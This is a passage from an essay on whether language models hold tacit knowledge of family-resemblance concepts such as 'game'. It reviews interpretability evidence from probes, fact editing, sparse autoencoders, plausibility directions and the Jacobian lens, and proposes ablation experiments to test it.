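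Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as concepts become more ambiguous. But BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare, which doesn't fit that pattern. A more serious problem is that the academic pairs differ in subject and vocabulary, while the tweets are all about the 2020 American presidential election. Ponde and colleagues kept the source the same so that differences in platform or style couldn't produce a false separation. As a result, the hate-speech pair is the only one that shares a subject, and it is also the only one that people dispute. Either the shared subject or the dispute could explain the low ratio.

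Groups can also be easy to tell apart when the ratio is close to 1. Suppose each embedding has 2,880 numbers, as in GPT-OSS-20B, which vary independently and by the same amount within each group. If the groups differ in just one of those numbers, by six standard deviations, that number alone would be enough to sort the sentences with an error rate of about 0.1%. Yet the typical distance between groups would be only 1.003 times the distance within them, because the other 2,879 numbers contribute so much to both. Ponde and colleagues accept that low separation doesn't make classification impossible.

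Researchers could create the missing control by dividing the tweets by something that everyone agrees on but that doesn't change the subject, such as whether the writer claims to have voted already. If that division also had a ratio close to 1, the result for hate speech would not be evidence about disputed categories. If the ratio were clearly higher, ambiguity would become a more plausible explanation. Researchers could then train a probe on tweets that people agree about and check whether its predictions fall near the middle for tweets on which they disagree.

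## Whether internal category structure causes the judgements

If a probe can predict from a model's embeddings which activities people call games, the embeddings contain that information, but the model may not use it. Suppose a small network represents each activity by two numbers. The first is high for activities that people write about with the verb "play", and the second is high for activities that people do for fun. The network outputs "game" whenever the second is above 0.5. The two numbers are nearly always both high or both low, so a probe that reads only the first will predict the network's outputs very well. But setting the first number to zero for every activity would not change any of those outputs.

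In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which set of grammatical rules guides a speaker when many sets fit her sentences. Budding argues that experimenters can test this by intervening inside a system, because two systems that behave identically may respond differently when someone changes their parts.

### How interventions work

A model's internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers, h. Researchers usually look for a concept as a direction v in the space of such lists, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·v measures how much of the concept the state contains. To remove the concept, they calculate

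h′ = h − (h·v)v

and let the model continue from h′. If the small network's state is (0.9, 0.8) and v is (0, 1), this gives (0.9, 0), and the network stops answering "game". Researchers can also add a multiple of v to the state, or swap the amounts of two concepts. A more permanent method is to edit the model's weights.

Removing almost any direction might damage the model a little and change its answers, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of removing a random direction and check that unrelated answers stay the same. Removing a direction the model does use can also leave its answers unchanged if the model has a second copy of the same information.

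### Davies's three conditions

Budding explains Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

1. Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs must represent something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. Causal systematicity: answers that share a pattern must have a common cause inside the network. One mechanism should produce all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised every sentence separately would fail this condition even if it gave the same answers.
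3. Syntactic structure: inputs that share a pattern must also share some physical property inside the network, such as activity in the same unit, which sets the common mechanism going. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

Davies thought neural networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. Such a network represents a word by a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern changes with context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing can trigger the same mechanism each time, so the network fails the second condition as well.

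Budding replies that the third condition is too strict. Similar inputs only need to produce nearby patterns, so that the network can process them in the same way, and embeddings achieve this. For a repeated word, a transformer arguably meets even the strict condition, since "coffee" starts with the same embedding in every sentence and only later layers change it. The weaker condition matters more for paraphrases and for a category like "game", whose members have different names. But closeness doesn't guarantee a common mechanism. "Racket" may be close to "tennis", but a competent model must still treat them differently when asked which is a game.

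### What fact editing shows

Budding's main evidence for causal systematicity is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed where a language model located the Eiffel Tower. They first corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original values piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The most important values were in the middle layers, in parts of the transformer called multilayer perceptrons. Meng and colleagues suggested that these work like a lookup table, where the name of a thing retrieves its properties. They then edited the weights so that the tower's name retrieved a new location.

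Each edit to GPT-J targeted a single sentence, but the model's answers to paraphrases usually changed too, while its answers about other things usually didn't. We would expect this pattern if every answer about the tower had a common cause. The pattern wasn't perfect, though, and GPT-J is now an old model.

She also discusses a follow-up by Hase and colleagues, who found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited place. Budding suggests that the common cause may be spread over several layers, some of them redundant. The same units may also take part in unrelated processes, so an edit could unintentionally change other facts.

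Hase and colleagues' result seems to count more against the proposed location of the common cause than against its existence, because the model's answers to the paraphrases still changed together. But an edit adds something to a model, so it could create the common cause it appears to reveal. Before the edit, the model might have used a separate memory for each paraphrase, and the new information might have overridden them all. Removing information avoids this problem, because if one removal makes the model fail on every paraphrase and on little else, its answers must already have depended on something in common.

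### One cause or several overlapping ones

Judgements about a family-resemblance concept might not all share a single cause, though it makes sense to look for one behind every answer about a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Suppose a network has to recognise four items with the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD. It has a separate detector for each feature and accepts anything with at least three of them. If we disable the detector for A, the network rejects ABC, ACD and ABD but still accepts BCD. Each detector contributes to only three of the four judgements.

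This network does have a common cause further on, the unit that counts the detected features, and disabling it would affect all four judgements. But a shared step counts as tacit knowledge of a category only if it is specific to that category. Otherwise the step that produces the word "yes" could count, even though a system may also use it to answer questions about the weather. A unit that did nothing but count features of games would qualify, but a language model may have no such unit.

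Davies's condition is flexible because he defines causal systematicity relative to a pattern. A model could have one mechanism for competitive games and another for games that amuse small children, with tennis depending partly on both. It would be systematic relative to each pattern, though perhaps not relative to "game" as a whole. It seems reasonable to call this tacit knowledge of games if a few such mechanisms overlap and together account for most of the judgements. This relaxes Davies's condition but preserves his contrast with memorisation, where each answer has its own cause.

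Budding also distinguishes two senses of "tacit". In the first, observers need special tools to find a rule but can describe it once found. In the second, a structure guides behaviour but cannot be meaningfully described, even in principle. A hidden definition of "game" would be tacit only in the first sense, as would a set of overlapping mechanisms if researchers could identify what each one responded to.

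### Features that split and features with gaps

To test for overlapping mechanisms, researchers first need candidates. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal states of a language model. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers in a state, by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly. The autoencoder tries to separate them by rebuilding each state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the calculation, which in the notation used above is

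f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here h is the model's state, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the W's and b's are numbers set by training. Each entry in f measures how active one feature is. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises activity in f, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then name each feature after the inputs that activate it.

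As an autoencoder's dictionary gets larger, a feature for "maths" may split into features for "algebra" and "geometry". *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an autoencoder with features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation marks in general. The number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers choose. Concepts with clear definitions split too. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a small one. So if an autoencoder had features for board games, card games and ball games but none for games, that would not by itself show that the model has no common core for "game".

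Features can also have unexpected gaps. Chanin and colleagues found one that was active for most words starting with S but not for "short", which activated its own feature instead. This happens because training penalises total activity. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for "short" is (0, 1), so the state for the word "short" is (1, 1). Rebuilding that state from the two separate directions requires an activity of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single feature pointing diagonally between them can rebuild it with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces total activity by including "starts with S" in the feature for "short" and leaving the general feature inactive.

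Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. Setting the "short" feature to zero made the model much worse at identifying the word's first letter. When they first removed the part of this feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, setting the rest to zero no longer had a significant effect. The more specific "short" feature therefore contained the information common to words starting with S. Every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, had gaps of this kind.

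Splits and gaps occur even for "starts with S", which has an exact definition, so they are not good evidence that a concept lacks a common core. If the "game" feature were inactive for patience, the card-game feature might have absorbed it. Researchers could check by finding the direction that best separates games from other activities, then removing only that part of the card-game feature. If the model no longer counted patience as a game, the autoencoder had hidden a common core. If the model still counted patience as a game, but stopped when they removed the rest of the feature, it would seem to have a separate mechanism for classifying card games as games.

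### Directions that predict graded judgements

Researchers can also build directions from contrasting examples instead of searching through an autoencoder's features. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for the plausibility of events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they took sentences that differed mainly in plausibility, subtracted the model's state at the end of one from its state at the end of the other, and averaged the differences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting directions usually separated the categories in new sentences at least as well as the probability of the sentence did.

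Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the directions could predict how people's answers to a case would split. They measured each sentence along three of the directions, then predicted the proportion of people who gave each answer using a statistical model fitted to the other sentences. The table shows the actual and predicted percentages of people who called the event possible in some of their examples. The directions come from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

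| Event | People | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions came from sentences that experts had sorted into sharp categories, yet positions along them reflected people's graded judgements. The directions were also better than random ones at predicting which cases people disagreed about. Because the statistical model learned from people's answers, these comparisons matter more than the close match in a few chosen examples.

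The evidence that the directions affect the models' behaviour is preliminary. When Lepori and colleagues added them to the internal states of two models, the models' text became stranger. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. With the "impossible" direction added, it continued with a new song, and with the "inconceivable" direction, a smile. But they measured success mainly by how improbable the new text was under the unmodified model, and any disruption could make text improbable. They also didn't remove a direction from a model and check whether it still judged plausibility correctly. One analysis left out directions one at a time, but only from the statistical model of people's answers.

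The same design would suit "game". Games differ from work, ceremonies and fights in different ways, so researchers could use pairs of descriptions to build a direction for each contrast. They could then test whether the positions of new activities along these directions predict the proportion of people who call them games. Unlike Lepori and colleagues, they should then remove the directions from the language model and ask it about the same activities.

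### Representations that a model can put into words

A model might use one representation of "game" to classify activities and another to talk about games. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something similar for other concepts in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the model's state affects its final-layer state, from which it predicts words, at the same position and later ones:

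J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

Here h_t is the state at position t, h_final,t′ is the final state at t or a later position t′, and E is the average over positions and a thousand texts. J gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word at some point. The method is called the Jacobian lens.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens before the model answered. When they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part built from the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers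 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

Another experiment comes closer to testing Davies's second condition. Swapping the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so one representation was a common cause of several judgements. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. This is better evidence than fact editing in one respect, because the swap uses directions the model already has and doesn't change its weights. But each trial concerned a single thing, such as France, so the experiment doesn't show whether judgements about chess and patience share a cause.

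The swaps didn't affect everything. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it reported that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The experiment used only eight passages, but the effect was very consistent.

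After a similar intervention, a model might deny that patience is a game yet still write about "playing" and "winning" at it. Researchers should therefore test how the model uses the concept as well as what it answers when asked directly. Another result suggests that some category judgements don't need these verbal representations. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active word directions at each position, over a range of layers. The model could still pick the odd one out of a set almost as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. However, they spared words that the model was likely to output next, which may have protected some of the answers.

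When a model read a list of animals, the lens showed related words such as "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" after the word "shark". After eight animals, it showed mostly animals, including some that weren't in the list. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the words for its members, which sounds like the exemplar account. But this version of the lens can only show single vocabulary items, so even a summary of what animals are like might appear as a list of animals.

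### Disabling the features of "game"

Researchers could test what causes a model's judgements about games by disabling candidate features one at a time and recording which judgements fail. The weighted sum from the earlier example illustrates what they might see. Amusement counts most towards being a game, skill and movement count against it, and anything with a total above zero is classed as a game.

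| Disabled feature | Judgements that change |
|---|---|
| Amusement | Rejects tennis, throwing a ball at a wall and ring-a-ring-a-roses |
| Winning | Rejects chess |
| Competition | None |
| Luck | None |
| Skill | Accepts war |
| Movement | Accepts war |

No single feature explains why all five are judged to be games. Patience still counts as a game when amusement and winning are both disabled, because luck gives it a total of 1. Researchers would therefore have to disable features in groups as well as one at a time, or they might conclude that none of them matters for patience.

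If a model used a definition like Suits's, disabling its representation of any one condition should make it reject every game, because every condition in a definition is necessary. In the exemplar model, deleting the memory of chess lowers the probability it assigns to chess being a game from 0.69 to 0.25, but lowers the probability for tennis only from 0.71 to 0.69. The failures would therefore help to distinguish the three accounts, because a model would fail on all games at once if it used a definition, on overlapping groups of games if it used weighted features, and mainly on one game at a time if it used remembered examples.

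The researchers should also disable whatever direction best separates games from other activities in the model's later layers. If this changed the verdicts on all games but not on furniture or birds, the verdicts on games would share a cause specific to games. If disabling individual features also caused overlapping failures, the two results together would be strong evidence of tacit knowledge of a family-resemblance concept. The model would have a single representation of "game" that different games activate for different reasons.

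Several of the studies above suggest precautions. The researchers should first confirm that disabling "amusement" stops the model from recognising amusement in other questions, since otherwise they may have disabled the wrong thing. They should also include newly invented activities, which the model can't have memorised as games. Finally, they should intervene before attention has copied the information elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, this copying had already happened, so changing the state at a word had little effect on the model's answer about that word's first letter.

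No published study seems to have done this experiment for "game". Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) probably came closest in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked four open models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" "Daxable" is an invented word, so the models had to rely on the relation between birds and robins. Some questions were about similar things outside the category. By one measure based on people's judgements, a bee is more similar to birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

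The models' answers matched category membership 79 to 90% of the time, but similarity to the category also made "yes" more likely. The overall correlation between similarity and the probability of "yes" was 0.26 to 0.68, depending on the model and the measure. The correlation is weaker evidence for an effect of similarity than it looks, because a model that went only by membership would probably show a positive correlation too, given that Rodriguez and colleagues chose half the non-members for being very unlike the category.

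Rodriguez and colleagues then used interventions to find the parts of the models' internal states that controlled the answers. These parts reflected both membership and similarity, and they concluded that the two are entangled. This is evidence against the models keeping a stored list of each category's members separate from a measure of similarity. But the interventions targeted the models' answers about whether members share a category's properties. A model could use similarity to answer those questions and still have a sharp rule for what counts as a bird.
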